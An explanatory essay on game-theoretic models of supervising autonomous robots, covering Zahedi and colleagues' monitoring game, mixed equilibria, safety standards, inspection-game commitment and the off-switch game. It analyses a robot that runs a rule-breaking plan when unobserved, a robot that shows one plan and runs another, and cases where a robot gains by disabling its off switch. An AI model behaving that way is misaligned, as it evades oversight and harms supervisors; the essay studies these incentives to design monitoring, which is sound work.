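# Safe equilibria for autonomous agents when randomised risky actions cannot guarantee safety

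## A supervised robot and the game theory needed to describe it

An autonomous robot often works under a supervisor, a person who is responsible for what it does and who may watch it and stop it. Watching takes time and attention that the supervisor could spend on other work. The robot uses resources such as fuel and computing time, and its planning software looks for the plan that uses the least. That plan may break a safety rule that the supervisor follows but never wrote into the software. The supervisor can stop the plan if they are watching, but otherwise the robot completes it and the supervisor takes the blame.

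The robot also does not know which supervisor's standards apply. One person may see no harm in a robot carrying hot coffee and a parcel on the same tray, while another would call it unsafe. Suppose the designers can give the robot a list of the standards a supervisor might hold. The robot can then compute a *safe plan*, which every supervisor on the list would accept, and a *risky plan*, which is more efficient but which at least one of them, called an *objecting supervisor*, would judge unsafe. The share of possible supervisors who would accept the risky plan is its *robustness*, written r. The safe plan tends to be less efficient because it has to satisfy everyone's rules at once. The robot's better choice of plan depends on whether anyone is watching, but whether watching is worthwhile depends on which plan the robot will run. Game theory is the standard tool for analysing such interdependent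 choices.

Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2019), at Arizona State University, posed the problem in this form in *Inference of Human's Observation Strategy for Monitoring Robot's Behavior*. A journal version, *A Game-Theoretic Model of Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, followed in February 2025. They found that often the game's only equilibrium has the robot picking the risky plan some of the time, and they rejected that solution because such a robot "cannot guarantee safety or feasibility for all human supervisors". Most earlier work on robots that plan around people assumed a single standard, known beforehand or easy to learn, so the robot could compute the plan that met it with the least effort. Other researchers had modelled a robot that is unsure what its person wants, and had shown that this uncertainty can lead it to let the person switch it off, but they assumed that the robot's only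 aim was that person's reward. Zahedi and colleagues object that this assumption fails when a third party rents the robot out, as with a ride-hailing car, or when the robot serves several supervisors, because such a robot has other jobs to finish and benefits from saving effort on this one.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A *game* is a formal description of a situation in which several players make choices that affect one another. In the simplest kind, the players choose at the same time, and a table lists each player's *payoff* for every combination of choices. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) defines a payoff as a number that reflects how desirable an outcome is to a player "for whatever reason". A robot can have payoffs without having desires. For example, its payoff could be the negative of its fuel bill. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare *expected payoffs*,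 which are averages weighted by probability.

A *pure strategy* is a single action chosen with certainty. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for choosing among actions with fixed probabilities, and its *support* is the set of actions with probability above zero. A robot that runs the risky plan once in a thousand jobs has the same support as one that tosses a coin between the two plans. Their accident rates differ greatly, but the same outcomes are possible for both.

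A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. John Nash showed in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies, only a *mixed equilibrium*, in which at least one player randomises. A player who randomises in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from every action in the support. If one action had a higher expected payoff, the player would do better to take it every time.

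A player's *maximin strategy* is the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff, where the worst case is the other player doing whatever lowers that payoff most. Choosing it doesn't require a forecast of what the other player will do, as equilibrium reasoning does. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium and maximin reasoning lead to the same strategies. In other games they can lead to quite different strategies. Supervising a robot is not zero-sum, because a plan that the supervisor stops halfway leaves both of them worse off.

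The outcome can also depend on *commitment*, which means fixing and announcing one's strategy before the other player chooses. If the announced strategy is mixed, the other player learns the probabilities but not which action will be drawn. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) studied an inspector with a limited number of inspections and an inspectee who is tempted to break the rules. The inspectee mixes between legal and illegal acts when the two choose simultaneously, but acts legally for as long as inspections remain when the inspector commits to the same random schedule.

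The last concept is the Bayesian game, in which a player may be one of several *types* with different payoffs, and the other player knows only how likely each type is. In Zahedi and colleagues' model, the supervisor accepts the risky plan with probability r and objects with probability 1 − r, and the robot weighs its costs over both possibilities.

### The game of Chicken

Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each can swerve or go straight. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, gives the game these payoffs, with the northbound driver's first in each pair:

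| | Southbound swerves | Southbound goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Northbound swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Northbound goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Two equilibria are pure. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves, so they don't crash, and neither driver could do better by changing only their own action. But the drivers can't tell from the table which equilibrium they are in, and if each goes straight expecting the other to swerve, they collide.

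There is also a mixed equilibrium. Let p be the probability that the southbound driver swerves. The northbound driver then expects:

- from swerving: p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−1) = p − 1
- from going straight: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10

The two expected payoffs are equal when 10p = 9, so p = 0.9. The northbound driver prefers to swerve if p is below 0.9 and to go straight if p is above it, and is willing to randomise only if p is exactly 0.9. The game is symmetric, so the northbound driver must also swerve with probability 0.9. Both drivers then swerve 81% of the time, exactly one swerves 18% of the time, and they crash 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Each driver's expected payoff is −0.1.

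In a mixed equilibrium, each driver's probability of swerving depends on the other driver's payoffs, so a heavier penalty on one driver does not make that driver take the risky action less often. Suppose a crash became ten times worse for the northbound driver alone, at −100. The northbound driver would still swerve 90% of the time, because that keeps the southbound driver indifferent, while the southbound driver would now swerve 99% of the time.

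The maximin strategy maximises a driver's worst-case expected payoff. A driver who swerves with probability s does worst when the other goes straight, and then expects −s − 10(1 − s) = 9s − 10. This is highest at s = 1, so the maximin strategy is to swerve always, which guarantees at least −1. Swerving with the equilibrium probability of 0.9 gives an expected payoff of −1.9 against a driver who always goes straight. If both drivers always swerve, both get 0, a little better than the −0.1 of the mixed equilibrium, but this is not an equilibrium because a driver who is certain that the other will swerve gains a point by going straight. Ganzfried regards maximin play as too conservative for many purposes. His ε-safe equilibrium supposes that an opponent acts to hurt the player with probability ε and otherwise best-responds.

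Commitment changes the picture again. Let the northbound driver announce, and be bound by, a rule of swerving 80% of the time. Since 80% is below the 90% threshold, the southbound driver's best response is to swerve every time. No crash follows, although one of the two drivers is still randomising and still has "go straight" in the support. (The northbound driver would earn more by announcing "straight" outright, so this is not the best commitment available, only a harmless one.)

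The same table also works when drivers are of different types. Suppose that 95% of oncoming drivers always swerve, that 5% never do, and that nobody can tell them apart. Going straight then earns 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 on average, and swerving earns −0.05. Going straight is the best response, but it guarantees a crash whenever the oncoming driver is of the type that never swerves. The expected payoff is an average over the people one might meet, so it can be positive even when one group of them is harmed every time.

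### Four standards of safety

Whether any of these strategies is "safe" depends on the standard of safety used. Four standards are common, and people who argue about safe robots do not always use the same one.

*Sure safety* means that no unsafe outcome can occur. In *Combinations of Qualitative Winning for Stochastic Parity Games*, Chatterjee and Piterman (2018) require every possible path to satisfy the condition, and they reserve this requirement for critical conditions that a designer will never compromise. In a one-round game, sure safety depends only on the supports of the players' strategies, so a crash at the bridge is possible exactly when both drivers' supports include "go straight".

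*Safety with probability one* requires only that the unsafe outcomes have a total probability of zero. Achieving a goal with probability one can differ from achieving it surely when play never ends. A robot that tosses a coin every minute and makes its delivery at the first head will deliver with probability one, but not surely, because it could toss tails forever. For safety in finite games, however, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* that a team that can stay safe with probability one can also stay safe surely. Intuitively, any accident happens after finitely many steps, and if each of those steps has a positive probability, so does the whole sequence.

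They also prove that, when safety is the only aim, a team that can make the probability of harm arbitrarily small has a strategy that makes it zero. This can fail when the team must also complete a task. In their example, two robots must get past a guarded door and cannot coordinate their random choices. The guard can turn back one robot per round, and the robots break if both try to cross in the same round. If each tries to cross with a small probability ε in every round, one eventually gets through with probability 1 − ε. The designer can make the chance of breakage as small as they like, but it reaches zero only if the robots let the guard keep them out forever.

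A *cap on the probability of harm* allows for that gap and quantifies it, usually by limiting the chance that a robot enters an unsafe state at any time during a run. An *acceptable average cost* assigns a cost to every unsafe event and limits the expected total. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety limit for machines that learn by trial and error, and lists the average-cost limit among the most popular. That limit is convenient to compute with because it has the same mathematical form as the reward the machine is already maximising.

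The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting that number to 0.01 also caps the probability at 1%. But a robot can meet the 1% cap and still exceed the 0.01 limit. If it enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred and stays there for fifty steps, it averages half an unsafe step per run. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the two limits are not equivalent. Their training method accepts either kind, and they used it to produce controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. The method's guarantee itself holds only with high probability, and they acknowledge that the version they ran on the machines does not meet all the assumptions behind it.

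A policy can meet a limit on average damage even if damage varies widely between runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a toy problem in which going left earns a point of reward and does a point of damage, and going right ends the run. If damage must stay within five points with probability one, the best policy always goes left five times and then right. If only the average must stay within five points, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so one run in six does no damage and about a third do more than five points.

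In this example of Chicken, a crash is the only unsafe outcome. The chance of a crash is capped at 1% per meeting, and each driver's average loss from crashes is capped at 0.1, which is equivalent to a 1% chance of losing 10.

| How the drivers play | Chance of a crash | Sure safety | Probability one | 1% cap | Average cost up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the 0.9 mix | 1% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
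| One uses the 0.9 mix, the other always goes straight | 10% | No | No | No | No |
| One always swerves, the other does anything | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pure equilibria fall under the bottom row, and they are safe only because one driver swerves. The driver who goes straight crashes if the other fails to yield. The mixed equilibrium passes two of the tests only because the limits happen to equal its crash rate, and only while both drivers keep to it. The period a cap covers matters just as much. Two drivers who meet a hundred times and play the mixed equilibrium each time have a 63% chance of at least one crash. To keep that chance under 1%, they would have to reduce the risk at each meeting to about one in ten thousand.

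## Why a robot's randomised risky plan cannot be safe for every supervisor

If a delivery robot and its supervisor take the place of the two drivers, the game keeps much of the structure of Chicken, except that the supervisor's worst outcome, a risky plan that nobody watches, is the robot's best. In the monitoring game of Zahedi and colleagues, the robot and the supervisor meet once and have no shared history, so the supervisor has no record on which to base trust in the robot.

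### The monitoring game

The robot chooses between the safe plan and the risky plan. The supervisor chooses among three actions:

- *check the plan* before the robot starts, and reject it if it breaks their rules
- *watch the execution*, and stop the robot partway if necessary
- *not observe* the robot at all

Zahedi and colleagues treat the choice not to observe as trust, because a supervisor who doesn't observe has no protection if the robot runs the risky plan. Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) also treat trust as reduced monitoring in their game-theoretic model, in *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*.

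Making a plan and running it both lower the robot's utility, and the robot incurs a penalty if the supervisor stops the plan before it finishes. The robot is not malicious, meaning that it never shows the supervisor one plan and then runs another, and it cannot change plans once it has started. Inspecting a plan takes the supervisor time, and the supervisor stops a plan only if it breaks the supervisor's own rules.

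In the worked example, a robot has to bring an employee a cup of coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. Under the safe plan it delivers the coffee, goes back down a long corridor for the parcel, and delivers that. Under the risky plan it puts both on one tray and makes a single delivery. There are two possible supervisors. One accepts both plans, and the other objects to the tray because the coffee could spill and ruin the parcel, so r is 0.5. The costs with the objecting supervisor are:

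| Cost | Risky plan | Safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot makes the plan | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| Robot runs the whole plan | 10 | 14 |
| Robot fails because the supervisor stops it | 20 | none |
| Supervisor checks the plan | 0.885 | 0.95 |
| Supervisor watches the execution | 1.5, up to the moment they stop it | 8 |
| Supervisor has to reject the plan after a check | 0.95 | none |
| Supervisor has to stop the robot partway | 8 | none |
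| Supervisor misses a violation | 20 | none |

The robot's running costs come from a standard planning program, and its planning costs are scaled up from computing times of 0.177 and 0.19 seconds. The two largest costs are more arbitrary. Zahedi and colleagues set the robot's penalty at twice the running cost of the risky plan and derived the cost of a missed violation by counting the differences between the strictest and the laxest standard. They did not measure how much a ruined parcel harms a supervisor. The order of the costs matters more than their size, above all the assumption that missing a violation is worse for the supervisor than catching one. They justify this assumption by noting that the supervisor eventually finds out, and then takes the blame for both the violation and the failure to supervise.

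Adding up the costs gives the payoffs, with the robot's first in each pair:

| | Supervisor checks the plan | Supervisor watches the execution | Supervisor does not observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot runs the risky plan** | −23.54, −1.835 | −26.54, −9.5 | −13.54, −20 |
| **Robot runs the safe plan** | −17.80, −0.95 | −17.80, −8 | −17.80, 0 |

With a supervisor who accepts the tray, the game is easy. The robot runs the risky plan, the supervisor gets on with other work, and neither could do better. With an objecting supervisor there is no such resting point. The proof given by Zahedi (2023), in *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same game, rules out the risky plan paired with a supervisor who does not observe. The other pairs fail too:

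- If the robot runs the risky plan and nobody observes, the supervisor does better by checking (−1.835 instead of −20).
- If the supervisor checks, the robot does better with the safe plan (−17.80 instead of −23.54).
- If the robot runs the safe plan, the supervisor does better by not checking (0 instead of −0.95).
- If nobody checks, the robot does better with the risky plan (−13.54 instead of −17.80), which leads back to the start.

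The supervisor does better by checking the plan than by watching the execution, whichever plan the robot has made. In any equilibrium, the supervisor therefore watches the execution with probability zero.

### The mixed equilibrium

Zahedi and colleagues reject the mixed equilibrium without calculating it. Their payoffs determine it, so the figures that follow are derived from those payoffs, not reported in their paper.

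Let p be the probability that the robot runs the risky plan. The objecting supervisor then expects:

- from checking the plan: −1.835p − 0.95(1 − p) = −0.95 − 0.885p
- from not observing: −20p

These are equal when 19.115p = 0.95, so p is about 0.0497. If the supervisor checks with probability c, the robot's expected value is −17.80 for the safe plan and −13.54 − 10c for the risky plan. The two plans are equal when c = 0.426.

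In equilibrium, the robot runs the risky plan about 5% of the time and the supervisor checks about 43% of the time. The supervisor catches the risky plan in 2.1% of tasks and misses it in 2.9% (0.0497 × 0.574). Over 100 independent tasks, the chance of at least one unseen violation is about 94%.

Under this arrangement, the robot's expected payoff is −17.80, exactly what it would get by always running the safe plan. The supervisor's is −0.99, slightly worse than the −0.95 they would get by checking every plan of a robot that always behaved safely.

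As in Chicken, punishing the robot more heavily does not make it choose the risky plan less often, because that 5% probability depends only on the supervisor's costs. If the designers double the robot's penalty for failing from 20 to 40, the robot still chooses the risky plan 5% of the time, but the supervisor needs to check only 14% of plans to keep the robot indifferent. Unseen violations therefore rise from 2.9% to 4.3% of tasks. Halving the supervisor's cost of checking would lower the probability of the risky plan to about 2.5%, and only free checking would lower it to zero.

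The results also depend heavily on the assumption that the robot is honest about its plan. If it could show one plan and run another, checking plans would be useless, and the supervisor would have to watch the execution, which reduces its payoff by 8 per safe delivery. In that game's equilibrium, the robot runs the risky plan 43% of the time, the supervisor watches 33% of the time, and 29% of tasks end in an unseen violation.

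All these figures assume the robot knows that its supervisor objects to the risky plan. In the full Bayesian game it doesn't, and half of its possible supervisors accept the tray. Suppose each supervisor knows in advance whether the risky plan would break their rules. Those who accept the plan never check. Objecting supervisors must then check 85% of plans to keep the robot indifferent. The robot still chooses the risky plan 5% of the time, so they miss a violation in about 0.7% of tasks.

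If r is above about 0.57, the robot is not deterred even when every objecting supervisor always checks. The full game then has a pure equilibrium in which the robot always makes the risky plan and objecting supervisors always check and reject it. The wording of Zahedi and colleagues' proposition suggests that there is no pure equilibrium whenever some possible supervisor objects, but their proof treats the objecting supervisor separately. In the full game, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on r and the costs.

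They make an exception for values of r close to 1, where the supervisor can reasonably leave the robot alone, though they call such values highly unrealistic. With the delivery robot's costs, a supervisor who can't tell beforehand whether the plan will break their rules stops looking once r passes about 95%. The supervisors whose rules it does break are then in the same position as the drivers who never swerve. They suffer a violation on every task, even though the average is good.

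### The support argument

Zahedi and colleagues' reason for rejecting the mixed equilibrium can be stated as a condition. A robot's mixed strategy is certain to be safe for every supervisor on a list of possible supervisors, however much or little they monitor, if and only if every plan to which it gives positive probability is safe for all of them.

If everyone on the list accepts every plan in the support, no draw can produce a violation. If somebody objects to a plan in the support, a violation can occur, because in the equilibrium above there is a positive probability that this person is the supervisor on duty, that they are not looking, and that the robot draws that plan.

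The condition must hold however much the supervisors monitor, because a supervisor who checks every plan is surely safe even if the robot always makes the risky one. That safety comes from the supervisor's constant attention, which the game is meant to reduce.

When Zahedi and colleagues call a mixed equilibrium "inappropriate" for their setting, they are objecting to the risky plan in its support, not to randomising. The robot could toss a coin to decide whether to fetch the coffee or the parcel first, in two separate trips, and no supervisor in the example would object to either order. A robot that always runs the risky plan uses a pure strategy, and it is less safe than the mixed equilibrium.

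Removing the risky plan would not lower the robot's payoff as long as the supervisor kept checking 43% of plans, since both plans give the robot −17.80. But a supervisor who knew that the risky plan was gone would have no reason to check, and an unchecked robot would raise its payoff by 4.26 per task by returning to the risky plan. Something outside the equilibrium must therefore keep the robot on the safe plan, such as a binding rule or, as Zahedi and colleagues propose, a supervisor who checks often enough to stay within a "trust boundary".

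### Probabilities without dice

Many game theorists doubt that a mixed strategy describes someone tossing a coin. If the robot's 5% represents something other than a coin toss, the argument may not apply. In their lecture notes *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) discuss several other interpretations and criticise most of them.

The probabilities could be shares of a population of robots. A supplier might have 1,000 delivery robots, of which 950 always run the safe plan and 50 always run the risky one. No robot randomises, and a supervisor who hires one at random faces the same odds as before. But a supervisor who objects to the risky plan and gets one of the 50 has a robot that breaks their rules on every task.

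Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered a rationale for randomised choices that economists now call purification. Each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, and only that player sees the variation. Everyone plays a definite best response, but the choices look random to an outsider. For example, the robot might measure its battery level before each task and always run the risky plan on the 5% of tasks where saving energy is worth most, and never on the rest. Osborne and Rubinstein also object that such behaviour is fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs can alter how often he takes each action, and so upset everyone else's expectations. Similarly, a new battery could change how often the robot runs the risky plan, and so upset the expectations of others.

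On the interpretation most favourable to the robot, the probabilities in a mixed strategy describe the supervisor's beliefs about what the robot will do. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Brandenburger and Aumann, 1995) treats a mixed strategy as other players' conjecture about what someone will do, while each player takes one definite action. In a two-player game, if each player knows the other's payoffs, conjecture and rationality, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The robot might then run the safe plan every time while its supervisor, who cannot be sure of this, puts the chance of the risky plan at 5%.

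Such a robot would be surely safe, but the equilibrium gives no reason to expect one. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that under this reading an equilibrium predicts only that each player takes some best response to the equilibrium beliefs. Both plans are best responses for the robot, so the equilibrium does not predict which one it runs. An engineer who had read the robot's code could say which, and a safety guarantee would have to rest on that knowledge.

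Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of "strategy" does not fit the way theorists apply the word, and that this often causes confusion. A robot's strategy is less ambiguous than a person's because it is a program that somebody wrote. Its designers can check whether the program draws random numbers and whether any branch leads to the risky plan. The support argument concerns only the branches that do, so it holds under every interpretation of "strategy" in which the robot might run the risky plan.

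People sometimes randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein mention tax authorities, which audit at random and want taxpayers to know it, so as to influence what taxpayers do. A supervisor has the same reason to check at random. The robot's reason would be closer to an older idea, that players randomise to conceal what they are about to do. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* traces this idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern. If supervisors could predict which tasks the robot would use the tray for, they would check exactly those.

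### Accepting a small risk

Sure safety is a demanding standard, and it is probably excessive for a robot handling coffee and parcels. People accept small risks from machines all the time, and even a robot running the safe plan can trip. Zahedi and colleagues are not entirely consistent about requiring sure safety, since in one place they write more cautiously that probabilistic guarantees "might not be an acceptable solution in our settings". A reader who accepts a cap on the probability of harm can reject their argument as stated.

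The mixed equilibrium still has a problem under a cap, because nobody chose its risk level. The 5% is the rate at which checking and not checking are equally good for the supervisor, and it doesn't depend on how much risk the public would tolerate.

Suppose an organisation wants at most a 1% chance of an unseen violation over 100 tasks. That allows about one violation in 10,000 tasks, and the equilibrium rate with an objecting supervisor is almost 300 times higher. The designers could meet the cap by programming the robot to run the risky plan only once in 10,000 tasks, but this is not an equilibrium. At such a low rate the supervisor does better by never checking, and an unchecked robot that minimises its own losses would run the risky plan every time. The organisation would have to enforce the low rate by some other means, which could presumably also stop the robot from ever running the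 plan. Whether to rule out the plan entirely depends on how the robot's saving on that one task, 4.26 points in this example, compares with the 20 points an objecting supervisor would lose.

It also matters whose risk the cap limits. An average over all supervisors includes those who don't mind the tray, so with r at 0.5 it is half the rate that objecting supervisors experience. With r at 0.9 it would be a tenth of that rate.

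### When no plan suits everyone

The model assumes that a safe plan exists, but supervisors' standards can contradict each other. If one supervisor forbids the robot to carry coffee and a parcel together, and another forbids a second trip down a busy corridor, no delivery plan satisfies both.

Randomising does not help either. If the robot tosses a coin between one trip and two, each supervisor faces a possible violation, whereas following either plan consistently would leave one of them surely safe. Someone might still prefer the coin toss on grounds of fairness, because it spreads the burden. To be safe for everyone on the list, the robot would have to decline the task or find out who is on duty. Zahedi and colleagues doubt that methods for communicating constraints would work in their setting, because the robot would need a two-way channel to identify conflicting rules and explain itself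 to the supervisor. That is a serious obstacle when there are many complicated standards, but in the coffee example the robot would only need to ask one question about the tray.

A safe plan can also exist but require too many resources to be practical. The delivery robot's safe plan uses 31% more resources than the risky one, including those spent on planning. The difference grows with the length of the corridor, because the safe plan makes the robot travel it two extra times. Adding a standard to the list can increase the minimum resources a safe plan needs but never reduce them, so designers who want to be thorough may end up with a robot that hardly does anything. They can shorten the list, but the guarantee covers only the supervisors on it. The support argument doesn't determine how long the list should be.

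### Judged safety and actual safety

In the monitoring game, a plan is unsafe if it breaks the supervisor's rules, which covers breaches of social norms and plans the supervisor thinks will not work. Zahedi notes that a person's idea of the best way to do a task may come from their own abilities, from watching experienced users or from their institution, and may not be best for the robot. A supervisor who objects to the tray may be wrong about the danger of spilling. Wrongly accepting it is more serious, and if every supervisor on the list overlooks the same hazard, a hazardous plan counts as safe.

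This limits how useful the guarantee is, but the support argument still holds because it works with any definition of an unsafe outcome. Designers who know of a physical hazard that supervisors tend to overlook can add it to the list as one more standard, as if another supervisor always objected to it, but they can't do this for hazards nobody has thought of. A supervisor's mistaken objection still matters in the model, because the supervisor has to answer for a plan that broke their rules even if nothing was spilled.

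### A robot with no costs of its own

When the supervisor objects, the monitoring game has no stable pair of fixed choices, because the robot saves effort in a way that leaves the supervisor worse off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot without that conflict. It aims only to benefit one person but is unsure what that person wants. The robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the robot acts, both receive U, the action's value to the person, which may be negative. If it is switched off, both receive 0.

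If the person is rational, they allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then gives the robot the good outcomes and spares it the bad ones. Suppose the tray is worth 4 to a supervisor who accepts it and −20 to one who objects, and the robot is 90% sure of acceptance:

- acting at once is worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6
- waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6
- switching off is worth 0

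The robot waits, even though it is fairly confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the supervisor is rational, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In that case waiting is the robot's only best action, so it has no reason to randomise. If the robot instead had a private saving of 4.26 from the tray and no share in the supervisor's loss, it would do better by acting at once, unless the supervisor could punish it for that.

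The off-switch game result also assumes that reviewing proposals does not lower the supervisor's payoff. The person in that game considers every proposal. If they instead approved a fixed share of proposals without reading them, the robot would learn nothing about U from their answers, and waiting would be worth no more than the better of acting and switching off. A busy supervisor in the monitoring game would often approve plans this way, since looking at each one lowers their payoff by at least 0.885.

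The person's judgement must also be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. When they model people who make occasional mistakes, the robot stops deferring if it is confident enough about what the person wants and the person errs often enough. A robot that knew U exactly would defer only to somebody who never made a mistake about it.

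*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when a robot and a person see different things, the robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Deferring is always optimal if the person is both perfectly rational and fully informed. The paper warns that simple measures meant to make an AI defer can backfire when information is incomplete. For example, a supervisor who checks the delivery robot's plan sees the route and the tray but may not see that the cup has a sealed lid. If the supervisor would stop the robot, a robot that cared only about the supervisor's good would serve them better by going ahead.

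## Letting the supervisor randomise instead of the robot

Zahedi and colleagues propose to keep the robot on the safe plan by having the supervisor randomise. The supervisor fixes the probabilities of checking the plan, watching its execution or doing neither, and the robot knows these probabilities before it picks a plan. If the robot is likely enough to be caught choosing a risky plan, the safe plan is its best choice on every task, and it has no reason to randomise. They compare the robot to a child who studies instead of watching television because a parent might come back.

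### The trust boundary

Let qN be the probability that the supervisor does not observe and qE the probability that they watch the execution. They check the plan with the remaining probability, 1 − qE − qN. Against an objecting supervisor, the risky plan gives the robot −23.54 if the supervisor checks it, −26.54 if they watch the execution and −13.54 if they do neither. Its expected payoff is therefore

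−23.54(1 − qE − qN) − 26.54qE − 13.54qN = −23.54 − 3qE + 10qN

The safe plan gives the robot −17.80 whatever the supervisor does. The robot prefers it when −17.80 is greater than the expression above, which rearranges to the inequality that Zahedi and colleagues published:

10qN − 3qE − 5.74 < 0

The *trust boundary* is the line on which the left-hand side equals zero. If the supervisor always checks, the robot loses 5.74 points by making the risky plan. It gets back 10 points whenever the supervisor skips a check, and it loses 3 more if the supervisor watches the execution instead, because the robot has then run part of the plan for nothing.

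A supervisor who only checks plans has qE = 0, so qN must be below 0.574, which means checking more than 42.6% of plans. A supervisor who only watches executions must watch more than about 32.7% of them. Zahedi and colleagues give 0.327 as the optimal monitoring rate for their user studies, in which they merged the two kinds of monitoring into one.

Watching executions deters the robot at a lower rate than checking plans does, but it costs the supervisor 8 points per safe delivery, against 0.95 for a plan check. At these published costs, watching 33% of executions costs about 2.64 points per task, and checking 43% of plans costs about 0.41. These per-task costs and all later figures for the delivery robot are calculated from the published payoffs unless the text names a source. Combining the two methods does not help, because on the boundary one percentage point of watching replaces only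 1.3 percentage points of checking.

| What the supervisor does | What the robot does | Supervisor's cost per task | Tasks with an unseen violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every plan | Always safe | 0.95 | None |
| Mixed equilibrium, about 43% of plans checked | Risky 5% of the time | 0.99 | 2.9% |
| Commits to checking 43% of plans | Always safe | 0.41 | None |
| Commits to watching 33% of executions | Always safe | 2.64 | None |
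| Commits to checking 42% of plans | Always risky | 12.37 | 58% |

The supervisor checks about as often under the 43% commitment as in the mixed equilibrium, and the robot's expected payoff is −17.80 in both. The supervisor's loss falls by more than half because the robot stops running the risky plan, which accounts for 0.61 of the supervisor's 0.99 loss in the mixed equilibrium.

This arrangement is also consistent with the support argument. The supervisor still randomises, but the robot's support contains only one plan, which everybody accepts, so it doesn't matter which tasks the supervisor skips.

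### An inspector who moves first

Game theorists had solved this problem decades earlier for arms control. They studied *inspection games*, played between an inspector and an inspectee that is tempted to break the rules. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the subject to work on disarmament in the 1960s and survey later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. They also show that commitment by the inspector, which they call leadership, applies naturally to these games. The trust boundary is the same solution with a robot as the inspectee.

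The idea goes back to *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966). Maschler assumed that the inspector may announce a mixed strategy in advance, while the inspectee, who has already promised to comply, cannot openly threaten to break that promise. Who benefits from commitment depends on this asymmetry. Suppose the robot could publicly commit to running the risky plan on 4.9% of tasks. Checking is worthwhile for the supervisor only when that share is above 4.97%, so they would never check. The robot would gain about 0.2 points per task, and the supervisor would suffer an undetected violation on about one task in twenty.

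von Stengel proves the result for any game with two actions on each side that meets a few conditions. The inspector must prefer to inspect a violator and to leave a complying inspectee alone. The inspectee must prefer to comply if inspected and to violate otherwise. Finally, at the inspection rate that leaves the inspectee indifferent, the inspector must be better off when the inspectee complies. The inspector's best commitment is then to exactly that rate, the same one as in the mixed equilibrium, and the inspectee responds by complying with certainty. The delivery robot's game meets all these conditions once watching is left out. At a checking rate of 42.6%, the supervisor loses 0.40 if the robot complies and 12.26 if it doesn't.

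Commitment also makes a heavier penalty useful. In the mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty does not lower the robot's rate of risky plans. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this result the "paradox of penalties" and reviews the debate over how robust it is. Under commitment, doubling the robot's penalty from 20 to 40 lowers the required checking rate to 14.2% and the supervisor's cost to 0.13, and the robot still complies every time.

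Raising the penalty always reduces how often the supervisor needs to check, though eventually only by a little. At 1,000 points, it would need to check only 0.43% of plans. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) proves a similar result for payments. An organisation delegates work to an AI agent and commits to inspecting some of it at random, for example 10% of the code modules that pass a first evaluation. The organisation could improve any contract by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more for inspected work, so no contract is the best one. In practice, something must limit the penalty or the payment. Very low checking rates are also easy to misjudge. If a robot facing the 1,000-point penalty underestimated the rate by half a percentage point, it would believe that nobody ever checked.

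### The tie at the boundary

At exactly 42.6%, both plans give the robot −17.80, and nothing in the theory so far gives it a reason to choose the safe one. Maschler avoided this problem by assuming that an indifferent inspectee picks the action that is better for the inspector. As von Stengel explains, later work derived that choice from the game itself. If the inspectee violated at the tie, the inspector could do better by committing to a slightly higher rate. But there is no smallest higher rate, so the inspector would have no best commitment. The inspectee must therefore comply at the tie in any equilibrium of this kind.

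Researchers call this a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, after the economist who first analysed games with a leader and a follower. The follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, whereas in the *weak* form it breaks them against the leader. The published inequality is strict because the robot is indifferent at exactly 42.6%, so a supervisor can avoid the tie by checking slightly more often. The robot's preference for the safe plan is still small at 43%, only 0.04 points out of almost 18.

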